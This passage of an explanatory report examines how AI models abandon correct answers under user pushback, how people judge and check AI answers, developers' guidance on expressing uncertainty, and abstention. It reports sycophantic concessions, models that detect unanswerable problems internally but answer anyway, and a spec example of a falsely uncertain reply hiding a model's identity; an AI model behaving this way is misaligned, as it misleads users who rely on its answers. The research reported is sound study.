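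The researchers also tried to increase pushback by making models begin their replies with "Wait a minute". They had noticed that the Qwen models, which pushed back most readily, used the word "wait" in over 95% of their working text, compared with 2.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The new opening increased pushback, and in English it brought some models up to the rate they reached when asked directly whether a statement was true. It also led models to object to some true statements, a problem that a warning about invented terms can also cause. Sycophantic phrases became less common but did not disappear.

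### When the user objects to a right answer

A user can also introduce a mistake after the assistant has answered correctly. UNESCO and University College London tested this for a report on climate information, *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, which they presented at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models in stages, first simply disagreeing, then claiming expertise, and finally supplying fabricated evidence.

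In *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, Das (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure. Every model gave in on some answers, and about eight in ten of these concessions came at the first sign of disagreement.

The eight tenths is a share of the lost answers, not of all the right answers. Suppose a model starts with 90 right answers out of 100 and ends with 57, so it loses 33. The first objection would overturn about eight tenths of those 33, or 26 answers, which is 29% of the original 90. That is still a lot for a message that contains no argument, but most of the right answers would survive all the objections.

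The news accounts differ on how many models endorsed false claims. Heath (2026) writes in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* that every model gave up its correct answers and confirmed false statements, including that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Global Issues says that only some models could be pushed into endorsing claims like that one. The Global Issues account fits the size of the drop better.

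Climate science is a favorable subject for an assistant because its main facts appear in an enormous number of texts. The best models answered 88% to 96% of textbook-style questions correctly, but only 71% to 77% of questions about whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. If models give up facts this well documented, they would probably give up "astragal" at least as easily. On the other hand, people have argued publicly and at length about climate change but not about door parts, so the training text also contains many examples of objections to the climate facts.

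### What a false correction leaves behind

If the person in the warehouse persuades the assistant that the strip is called a mullion, its next answers may also use the wrong word, because the false correction and the assistant's concession stay in the model's input. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) examined what happens after such a concession in *Knowledge After Collapse*.

They started from 1,500 factual questions and kept only those that a model answered correctly in two different wordings. They then pressed the model to accept a particular false answer, in up to four messages: a contradiction, a confident assertion, repeated insistence and an appeal to authority. As soon as the model adopted the false answer, they saved the conversation and ran separate tests. In one test they asked the question again in the same conversation, and in another they asked it in a new one. The table shows five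 of the eight small models they ran on their own equipment. The last two columns cover only the questions on which the model had adopted the false answer.

| Model | Adopted the false answer, % | Right when asked again in the same conversation, % | Right in a new conversation, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.8 | 8.0 | 89.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 89.7 | 54.0 | 95.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 82.6 | 93.0 | 97.5 |
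| Qwen 3.5 9B | 55.4 | 89.9 | 95.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 92.5 | 100.0 | 87.1 |

Llama 3.2 3B accepted almost every false answer and usually failed to give the right one afterwards, but in a new conversation it was right 89% of the time. The DeepSeek model accepted false answers nearly as often, but gave the right answer every time the question came up again. Its score in new conversations was lower, partly because strict grading rejected some right answers for being full sentences. A model like this may give the false answer in only one message, but a user who has just received that answer has no reason to ask again.

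The comparison is somewhat biased against the old conversation, because the final question was also worded differently. In a follow-up that kept the wording the same, Llama 3.2 3B was right in 16 of 46 cases when it could see the whole conversation and in 41 when it could see none of it. The differences for the Qwen and DeepSeek models were too small to be statistically reliable. Dutta and colleagues also tested six larger models through online services. In the 87 cases where these models adopted a false answer, they were then right 79 times in the same conversation and 75 times in a new one. A new conversation therefore helps some models a great deal and others not at all. It also isn't always a clean start, because some assistants carry notes about the user from one conversation to the next.

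A model that doesn't return to the right answer may abstain or hedge instead of repeating the false claim. In one set of 126 conversations, 68 of the later answers were right, 20 explicitly repeated the false claim, and 36 abstained or hedged, which at least warns the user that something is uncertain.

The way the user phrased the claim also mattered. In 167 saved conversations, models repeated the false answer 70 times when the earlier messages asserted it, but only 13 times when those messages presented it as an unverified quotation. This is hardly surprising, since the word "unverified" is itself a warning, but users can choose to say "someone told me it's a mullion" instead of "it's a mullion". Models also adopted the false answer less often when the pressure was milder or worded differently. Across 12 other ways of contradicting the model, adoption was on average 13 to 29 percentage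 points lower than with the researchers' standard contradiction, depending on the model, so any single figure for how often a model accepts a false answer partly reflects the wording used to test it.

### One question in three wordings

Suppose the person in the warehouse wrongly believes that the strip is called a mullion. Both words are real, so unlike a question about a "leaf batten", this one contains no unfamiliar name to put the model on its guard. The belief could reach the assistant in three ways:

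| Wording | What the user writes |
|---|---|
| Neutral | "Is the strip that covers the gap between two doors called a mullion?" |
| Leading | "Please recommend suppliers of mullions, the strips that cover the gap between two doors." |
| Insistent | "No, it's a mullion. I've fitted doors for twenty years." (after the assistant has answered "astragal") |

The news-rating company NewsGuard makes a similar distinction when it tests chatbots on false claims. It tests each claim with a neutral prompt, a leading prompt that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious prompt designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025).

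The neutral wording is the most likely to get a plain "no", because the only question is whether the claim is true. But in the test with the software engineering standard, most models rejected correct definitions as well as false ones, so a "no" would be better evidence if it came with the right term.

With the leading wording, the user asks for a list of suppliers, and the mistake is only a detail in the request. If the assistant behaved like the seven models in *Pushback in a Haystack*, it would have roughly a one-in-three chance of not mentioning the mistake. If it did object, it might only remark that "some manufacturers use the term astragal", halfway down a long reply. The user might then order the wrong part from an accurate list.

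The insistent wording adds a claim of expertise to the objection. The climate study suggests that the objection alone could make a model abandon a correct answer more than a quarter of the time, and that claiming expertise would raise that share. One model may then write "mullion" for the rest of the report, while another may return to "astragal" two paragraphs later, leaving the report with two names for the same strip.

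None of these studies tested technical terms like this one, so they are better evidence for how the three wordings rank than for how much they differ. Models may also be more likely to agree with a user about a name than about a fact, because names vary by region and trade, and "mullion" could be what people on that site call the strip.

### Users who are right

The easiest way to stop a model from accepting false corrections is to have it ignore all corrections. Dutta and colleagues tested a policy close to this. Whenever a model reversed an answer, the software asked it the same question in two new conversations, worded differently each time, and used the answer if both replies agreed or abstained if they didn't. In tests on two small models, false answers that persisted fell from 2 in 200 to none. But in a separate set of cases where the user's correction was valid, right answers fell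 from 163 in 200 to none, because the new conversations left out the user's evidence along with any misleading remarks.

An assistant that never accepts corrections would be especially bad for questions about recent changes, such as a renamed part, because the user may know about changes that aren't in the model's training data.

Whether an assistant does more good than harm by changing its answer after an objection depends on who is objecting. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 90 of them right, and changes 29% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones when someone objects. (The 29% is the estimate from the climate study, and the other figures in this example are invented.) A user who knows nothing about the subject and writes "I don't think that's right" after every answer will overturn about 26 right answers and 8 wrong ones. About three quarters of those changes are for the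 worse, so the common question "Are you sure?" is a poor test of an answer. A user who knows the subject, such as a door fitter asking about doors, might object to 9 of the wrong answers and mistakenly to 5 of the right ones. That would correct about 7 errors and lose only 1 or 2 right answers. Most studies of sycophancy have the user object only to right answers, so they measure the harm but not the benefit.

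An assistant could serve both users if it responded to their reasons instead of their insistence. The small models that Dutta and colleagues tested did this poorly. The researchers took 115 conversations in which a model had already adopted a false answer, tried several kinds of follow-up, and had software label the replies. When the user asserted the true answer without support, the models gave it in 110 cases, and adding verified evidence raised this only to 114. When the user repeated the false answer but included true evidence that contradicted it, the models gave the true answer in only 33.

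## Do people trust the answers as much as they deserve?

Users often have to decide whether to believe a statement with little to go on except its wording, as did the models that gave in to an insistent user. Their trust is warranted if they accept right answers and reject wrong ones. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) calls accepting a wrong answer "overreliance" and rejecting a right one "underreliance".

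A single figure for how much people trust an assistant hides both mistakes. Suppose an assistant gives three users the same 100 answers, 90 of them right:

| User | Right answers accepted (of 90) | Wrong answers accepted (of 10) | All answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizes every error | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Rejects one answer in ten at random | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Accepts everything | 90 | 10 | 100 |

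The top two users both accept 90% of the answers from an assistant that is right 90% of the time, so on average each trusts it as much as it deserves. But of 100 answers, the user who rejects at random accepts nine of the ten wrong ones and rejects nine right ones. That user would usually do better to accept everything, which would add only one error. So knowing how often an assistant is wrong doesn't help much without some idea of which answers are wrong.

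### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how well people can judge whether a model's answers are right. The 301 US participants each saw 40 questions from an academic multiple-choice test or a trivia collection, along with a model's answers, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers had picked many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got 50% to 63% of the questions right.

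For comparison, the researchers extracted the models' own confidence, which users don't normally see. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model gave to its chosen option. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

In randomly chosen pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' own confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right answer only 59% or 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

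In another experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Readers were more confident in answers with long explanations than with short ones, and least confident when there was no explanation. But long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They ranked 54% of pairs correctly with long explanations and 57% with none.

The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now outdated. Most participants knew little about the subjects, but that is often true of people who look something up. A more recent experiment, *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), used questions about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Participants rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.77 on average and wrong ones at 3.62, a small difference given that individual ratings typically varied by nearly a full point.

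Showing users the model's confidence would help only up to a point. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example of a model whose stated confidence is correct on average. Reducing its error rate from 25% to 5% by dropping the least certain answers would still discard more than half of the right ones.

### Explanations, links and hedges

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested which parts of a reply affect whether people accept its answer. They gave 308 US adults eight hard factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants chose between two answers after reading a reply from a fictional assistant that was right half the time. Some replies included an explanation, three links or both.

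| What the reply contained | Right answers accepted, % | Wrong answers accepted, % | Participants' own accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2 | 78.2 | 44.5 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | 47.7 |
| Answer and links | 73.4 | 68.2 | 52.6 |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9 | 76.9 | 51.5 |

The last column averages the published results for right and wrong answers. Participants accepted almost the same share of answers with links (71%) as without (73%). But they judged answers correctly 8 percentage points more often with links, because they accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones.

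Explanations led people to accept more answers, both right and wrong, but that doesn't mean assistants should stop giving them. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have been right 72% of the time with explanations alone and 69% with links alone. The researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, which probably explains why participants accepted more wrong bare answers than right ones.

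Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the Brazil example, Theta answered yes, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, a share of about half. Participants accepted 70% of the wrong answers with such contradictions, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations. Some participants evidently noticed the contradictions, but most accepted an answer they could have refuted using the numbers they were shown.

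Links can increase trust even when they are faulty. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults answers that Google's AI had given to nine searches, on subjects such as inflation and vaccines. Participants rated each answer on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7. Adding links raised the score by 0.09 points. When the researchers replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one, the score did not drop significantly.

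An increase of 0.09 on a seven-point scale is tiny, and participants may not have opened the one bad link. The experiment also measured people's opinions of an answer, mostly about policy, rather than whether they would act on it. The experiment is better evidence that people overlook bad links than that links make them gullible.

Links are also a poor clue to accuracy when nearly every answer has them. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash were told to cite their sources and included at least one link in about 98% of their replies. Models that cited sources more often were not reliably more accurate.

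Readers respond much more strongly to expressions of doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it was introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 80% with "I'm pretty certain it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which would fit about 25 judgments per phrase, so the exact order of similar phrases means little.

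In 2024 Sunnie Kim, the lead researcher of the Theta study, and colleagues also tested hedges by having 404 people answer medical questions. When the AI's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly, though they still accepted some of its wrong answers. Hedges help only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Otherwise they just lower trust in all the answers.

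Li and Aral found signs of such a general drop. In some answers they highlighted doubtful statements in orange, and in others they also highlighted well-supported ones in green. Across both versions, highlighted answers scored 0.16 points lower for trust than answers without highlighting. Trust fell more with orange alone, but Li and Aral report that it also fell when both colors appeared, so the green highlights did not make up for the orange ones.

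### Learning from experience

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn through use how far they can trust an assistant. Students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. Depending on the student's group, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The researchers used the fifth to measure how much the student now relied on it.

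In the first experiment, the students learned the correct answer after every conversation. In the fifth conversation, the assistant persuaded them 95% of the time if it had been right in the previous four, and 61% if it had been wrong in all four. In the second experiment, the students got no feedback, and the rates were 90% and 89%, so the earlier wrong answers made little or no difference.

A third experiment, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random and made the last test harder. On the fifth question, which the student had answered correctly and felt very sure about, the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often it succeeded.

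| | Assistant right in the first four conversations, % | Assistant wrong in the first four conversations, % |
|---|---|---|
| Student learned the correct answers | 67 | 21 |
| Student got no feedback | 38 | 48 |

The difference in the bottom row could be due to chance, but the one in the top row is large. Feedback protected students from an assistant with a bad record but made them more vulnerable to one with a good record. Students trusted the assistant from the start rather than building up trust gradually, and their trust fell only when they learned that it had been wrong.

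Even without feedback, students could sometimes tell true claims from false ones. Across the first two experiments, in the first conversation, which was about a question they felt sure of, the assistant persuaded them 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 57% of the time when it argued for a false answer. This difference disappeared for questions they felt unsure about. A door fitter might therefore notice when an assistant is wrong about doors, but is less likely to notice on questions they are unsure about, which are the ones they most need to ask.

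Unlike an ordinary assistant that makes a mistake, the assistant in these experiments was trying to persuade people, so the percentages may be too high for everyday errors. The need for feedback is more likely to apply to everyday use, because someone who looks up a term seldom finds out later whether the answer was right.

### What people say about checking, and what they do

In surveys, people describe themselves as fairly cautious. In an August 2025 Pew survey, 53% of US adults who had seen AI summaries in search results said they trusted them at least somewhat, but only 6% trusted them a lot. Three quarters of those who described their habits to Kelley and colleagues said they check AI output for mistakes at least sometimes.

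Browsing records give a different impression. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analyzed the March 2025 browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to let the Pew Research Center record it. The participants opened a page cited in an AI summary on only about 1% of visits to results with a summary. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of these visits, compared with 15% of visits to results without a summary. They were also more likely to stop browsing altogether when there was a summary.

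The surveys and the records disagree partly because the surveys count people who check, while the records count answers that get checked. Someone who checks one answer in fifty can truthfully say they sometimes check. In Kim and colleagues' data, 39% of participants opened at least one of Theta's links, but they did so for only 26% of the replies that had any. The Pew records also cover many searches that nobody would need to check, and they count only the first three links in each summary.

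People can also check an answer without using its links. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was right about half the time, and recorded which pages they opened. Many participants looked for evidence outside the chatbot's links, which made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages they visited. A study that counted only clicks on cited pages would have missed nearly all of this checking.

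But people's accounts of their own behavior were also inaccurate. When Yazan and colleagues asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 of the 199 said or implied that they checked some answers and not others. The records show that only 54 did so, at least with ordinary web pages, while 82 opened such pages for all six questions and 63 for none. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether they checked.

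These people knew that a browser extension was recording them, and many others had dropped out when asked to install it, so the sample probably contains more people who check answers than usual. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), which compared several assistants, people clicked on references at most about 12% of the time, and their satisfaction remained high. The 12% figure is well above the 1% in the Pew records, perhaps because people take more care in an experiment than at home.

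*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), another laboratory study, recorded how people summarized an article, planned a trip and did other tasks with an assistant whose answers contained planted errors. According to the summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), of the 77 participants, those who relied too heavily on the assistant often copied whole paragraphs and did not read the task properly. Some hesitated over a false statement and then accepted it anyway.

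One likely reason people accept an AI system's errors is the effort of correcting them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions from an AI system. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a more favorable view of AI.

Checking doesn't guarantee the right answer either. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Most of those who opened one still accepted the wrong answer, although the linked pages were generally accurate. In Yazan and colleagues' study, participants who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, but those who opened a larger number of ordinary web pages were not.

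### A speaker, an instrument or neither?

Suppose the person in the warehouse reads "astragal" in an assistant's reply and believes it is the right term. The belief is true, but philosophers disagree about whether the person now knows the term. The answer depends partly on the kind of trust the person placed in the assistant.

People learn much of what they know by taking someone's word for it, which philosophers call testimony. Richard Moran argued in 2005 that a speaker who tells you something also assures you that it is true and takes responsibility for its truth. In 1986 Annette Baier distinguished trust, which someone can betray, from mere reliance. In her example, Immanuel Kant's neighbors used his regular walks as a clock. If he had slept in, they might have been disappointed but not betrayed.

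If knowledge from testimony requires an assurance, users can't get that knowledge from an assistant alone, because nobody vouches for the sentence about the strip. A company could provide the assurance, or a court could hold the company responsible for what its assistant tells users. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But the chatbot's answer was about the airline's own fares, and companies that offer general assistants usually tell users to check what they read.

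Jennifer Lackey's account of testimony, published in 2008, requires less of the speaker. She imagines a teacher who doesn't believe in evolution but teaches it accurately because the job requires it. The pupils come to know something that their teacher doesn't believe. Lackey requires that the statement is reliable, and that the listener has no good reason to doubt it and some positive reason to accept it. An assistant's answer could meet these conditions even if the assistant has no beliefs.

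This comes close to treating the assistant as an instrument. People can learn the temperature from a thermometer even though it can't vouch for its reading. They need it to be accurate in the range where they use it and, on stricter accounts, they also need a reason to think that it is.

An assistant's reliability is hard to judge because it varies with the question. An assistant may almost never be wrong about common words and yet be wrong about a quarter of hard expert questions, and the user doesn't know which group a question about, say, the name of a door part belongs to. Philosophers call this the generality problem, because whether a source counts as reliable depends on how broadly one describes it. Unlike a thermometer, whose reading doesn't depend on what the user says, an assistant also often changes a right answer when the user objects.

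An answer can also be right by luck. Bertrand Russell described a man who looks at a stopped clock just when it happens to show the correct time. He has a true belief, but he doesn't know the time. If a model had learned almost nothing about door parts and produced "astragal" by chance, the user would be in the same position, and the answer would look the same as one based on what the model had learned.

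A third view is that users shouldn't think of the assistant as either a speaker or an accurate instrument. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater use the word in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Bullshitters don't care whether what they say is true, unlike liars, who care about the truth because they want to hide it. The three argue that a language model fits this description because its purpose is to produce text that looks like human writing. They also object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that the model has misperceived something, when it produces true and false sentences in the same way.

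If an assistant is indifferent to truth in a way that makes its answers worthless as evidence, the user can't know that the term it gives is right until they confirm it elsewhere. The assistant would only be suggesting a word to look up. That would still be useful for a reverse lookup, where finding the word is harder than checking it.

One reply is that users need answers to be connected to the facts, and a process can provide that connection whatever its purpose, as a thermometer does. Developers also reward correct answers in later training, and Steyvers and colleagues found that the models' internal confidence was higher for right answers much more often than chance would explain. Defenders of the indifference view can answer that common tests also reward lucky guesses, but this is a reason to doubt the connection's strength rather than its existence. Others object that Frankfurt's term,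 like "hallucination", describes a human failing and fits a program badly. Hicks, Humphries and Slater partly allow for this by distinguishing a "soft" kind of bullshit, which involves no intention to mislead.

Of these accounts, the instrument view and Lackey's seem to fit a reference question best, because they make knowledge depend on how reliable the answer is. People don't seem to treat assistants as instruments, though. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, a conversation persuaded students 42% of the time, compared with 17% for a single line stating the answer. In their fourth, students accepted an AI adviser's answer 83% of the time and a human's 65% of the time. Yazan and colleagues gave half of their participants a chatbot with a warm, enthusiastic manner. Those participants agreed with more wrong answers than the others did, though a friendly manner is no reason to trust an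 instrument more.

### Do fewer errors make the rest harder to notice?

If assistants are right more often, people will probably check them less. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which operators monitored automated systems less as failures became rarer. People who watch for a rare signal also get worse at detecting it, particularly over long periods. Similarly, students in Jones and colleagues' study who knew that the assistant had been right four times were much more likely to accept its next false answer.

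Discovering an error can counteract this. In *When Should I Trust This?*, participants' trust rose by an average of 0.45 points when they learned that an answer was right and fell by 1.42 when they learned that it was wrong, so one known error offset about three answers known to be right. But an assistant that is right 90% of the time gives nine right answers for every wrong one. If these changes simply added up, trust would keep rising even if users learned whether every answer was right.

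Each remaining error would then be more likely to get past the user, but the total could still fall. The number of wrong answers people accept depends on both the error rate and the share of errors they fail to reject:

accepted errors per 100 answers = wrong answers per 100 × share of wrong answers accepted

Participants accepted 77% of Theta's wrong answers when these came with an explanation and links, as many assistants' answers now do. At that rate, if an assistant gave 10 wrong answers in 100, users would accept 7.7 of them. If it then improved to fewer than 7.7 wrong answers in 100, they would accept fewer than before even if they stopped checking completely. So any drop of more than about a quarter in the error rate must reduce the number of wrong answers they accept. Leading models have improved by far more than that on hard questions in the past year.

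However, a user who now catches nearly all errors by checking every answer will let more through if they stop checking because the assistant has improved, as in the earlier example of an error rate that falls from 5% to 1%. This risk is greater for the 82 people in Yazan and colleagues' experiment who looked up all six answers than for the 63 who looked up none. People may also start to ask an assistant they trust about more important matters, and fewer errors could then do more harm.

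The errors that remain may also be harder to catch, even for attentive users. Yazan and colleagues had planned to use questions that AI models were known to get wrong, but current models answered most of them correctly, so they had to write new ones. The models still had trouble with questions on which web pages disagree or give information that is close to the right answer but doesn't quite fit the question. One asked which non-primates were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, in a 2001 study, but a 2006 study of Asian elephants became more famous, and several pages wrongly call it the first. A user who doubts an assistant's answer of "elephants" and searches the web may well find a page that agrees with it.

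## What should an assistant say when it is unsure, and how can a user check it?

If an assistant flagged the answers it was unsure of, users would know which ones to check. The companies that make assistants say they want this, and two of them have published documents on how their models should behave.

### What the developers ask for

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The model should express doubt "whenever doing so would (or should) influence the user's behavior", especially when the stakes are high. It should use everyday phrases such as "I think" and give percentages only on request. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI clarified in August 2026 how assistants should handle false premises and added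 a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) treats expressing uncertainty as part of honesty. It asks Claude to acknowledge its uncertainty where relevant and to sound neither more nor less sure than it is, but it doesn't rank outcomes or list phrases. Anthropic also counts "deliberately vague or non-committal answers" as dishonest when they are meant to placate someone or avoid controversy. Anthropic and OpenAI both regard needless caveats as a fault, and OpenAI said in March 2026 that an update to one of its models had reduced them.

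OpenAI wants the facts in an answer to stay the same however the user phrases the question. Anthropic wants Claude to tell people things they may not want to hear, and to disagree with experts when it has good reason.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents differ on whether an assistant's "I'm not sure" always has to be true. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business has told the assistant to hide which model it runs on, and "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred" is an acceptable reply. Anthropic lets Claude avoid confirming that a product uses Claude, but doesn't let it deny this. The difference is unlikely to matter to someone asking an ordinary factual question, such as one about a door strip.

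Models don't always meet these aims. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 short prompts, with GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The prompts cover 225 separate points, with an average of fewer than three prompts each, so the overall rates are weak evidence of how well a model expresses uncertainty.

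### When a hedge is better than no answer

OpenAI's ranking doesn't settle when a model should hedge, because that depends on how much better or worse each outcome is than the next. Suppose a confident right answer is worth 1 point, a hedged right answer 0.8, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −1 and a confident wrong answer −3. (The values are invented, but they follow the ranking.) If the model is right with probability p, the average scores are

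hedged answer: 0.8p − (1 − p)

confident answer: p − 3(1 − p)

The model should abstain when p is below about 56%, because even a hedged answer would score below zero. It should hedge when p is between 56% and about 91%, and answer plainly above that, where a confident answer scores higher than a hedged one. If errors did twice as much harm, the thresholds would rise to 71% and 95%.

A hedge is most useful when it specifies what is uncertain. If an assistant writes "This is called an astragal in American door hardware, but the name may differ elsewhere," the user knows what to check. "I may be wrong" could be added to any answer, so it doesn't help the user decide what to check. OpenAI recommends something similar for ambiguous questions. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the assistant should answer for Rochester, New York, and mention that the user may have meant another Rochester.

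Hedging takes some of the user's time, and experiments with readers have found that it can lower trust in right answers too. But for a reverse lookup, a hedged guess is often better than no answer, because it gives the user a word to look up.

### Two models and 100 questions

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions. The bold model gets 70 right and 25 wrong and abstains on 5. The cautious model gets 50 right and 3 wrong and abstains on 47. Choosing the cautious one loses 20 right answers and avoids 22 errors. If a right answer is worth 1 and an error costs k, the models are equally good when

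70 − 25k = 50 − 3k

which gives k = 20/22, or about 0.91. The cautious model is therefore better whenever an error does at least as much harm as a right answer does good, and the bold one is better when errors are cheap.

The table assumes that a correct term saves 10 minutes. The last row also assumes that checking an answer takes a minute and always reveals any error.

| How the user treats the answer | Cost of a wrong answer | Bold model, minutes saved | Cautious model, minutes saved |
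|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizes the right word on sight | 1 minute | 675 | 497 |
| Copies the term into a report unchecked | 60 minutes | −800 | 320 |
| Checks every answer | 1 minute | 605 | 447 |

The cautious model suits someone who won't check its answers, especially on questions about drug names, legal terms or parts to be ordered. Someone who is trying to remember a word or who checks every answer is better off with the bold model, because a bad suggestion does them little harm.

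Real models differ in the same way. On the hard AA-Omniscience questions, Gemini 4 Carbon gives 9 fewer right answers per hundred questions than Claude Fable 5.1, but also 17 fewer wrong ones. Carbon is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about 0.53 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

The cautious model in the example also abstains on the right questions. If the bold model had kept a random 53 of its 95 answers, about 39 would have been right and 14 wrong. A model can therefore abstain often without choosing the right questions to abstain on.

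### Asking a model to abstain

Developers or users can tell a model that it may abstain, but this can make it abstain far too much. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions. The prompt stated how sure the model had to be before answering, under the kind of error-penalizing rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed. At a required confidence of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", they abstained on 91%.

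The models were responding to that line rather than to the required confidence. With the line in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% should have made them abstain more often, but the abstention rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. The models also withheld many right answers, since they got 35% to 61% of the questions right when they had to answer them all.

One possible explanation is that the models couldn't tell how likely they were to be right. To test this, Moon told them the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked whether to give it or abstain. The required confidence still made almost no difference to their choices. Larger models may do better. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the penalty rose, though not enough.

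Training might teach a model to follow such a requirement, but the results so far conflict. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports the first successful training of a single model to answer only where it expects to meet an accuracy target stated by the user. Moon trained a different model with another method and found that it didn't consistently follow requirements that weren't in its training. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes training a separate selector to decide which of a model's answers to give. On a trivia test, the selector let through more answers than a filter based on the model's confidence, and a smaller share of them were wrong.

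*The Missing "I Don't Know"* cites work in which training a model on preferred answers reduced hallucinations but also made the model less useful.

### Does more reasoning help?

In the best-known test, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the working text that many models write before they answer made them worse at identifying questions they can't answer. The test gave 20 models more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, along with answerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions lack a necessary detail, such as how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the dog's weight is missing. Others rest on a false premise or ask about events after the model's training.

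One study compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, to isolate the effect of reasoning. On questions where the models should have abstained, the reasoning models did so 24% less on average, even in mathematics and science. Giving one of them more room to reason improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The reasoning models' working text often included doubts that their final answers left out. A system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

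Two pairs of models from early 2025 are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but later studies mostly agree:

- *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared six pairs. The reasoning models had a larger gap between how well they answered and how well they abstained.
- In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), GPT-5.4 abstained less at higher reasoning settings when it received impossible or ambiguous instructions for a robot.
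- *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) found that asking for step-by-step reasoning made existing abstention methods 2.6% less accurate on average.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding only correct final answers during training teaches models to always give an answer. If so, the problem comes from the rewards, not from reasoning itself, and better rewards could fix it, as the title of the six-pair study suggests. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models can detect internally that a problem has no solution but fail to say so.

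Most of these tests use questions that nobody could answer as asked. A question about the name of a door part does have an answer, and reasoning may help a model find it. A user looking up a term therefore has no clear reason to turn reasoning off, but shouldn't take long reasoning as a sign that the model would have said so if it didn't know.

### Putting a number on it

A user who knew the probability of an error could work out whether an answer was worth checking. At the earlier break-even rate of 1.7%, even an answer that is 97% likely to be right is worth checking, because it has a 3% chance of being wrong. A phrase such as "I'm fairly sure" is too vague to show whether the chance of error is above or below the break-even rate.

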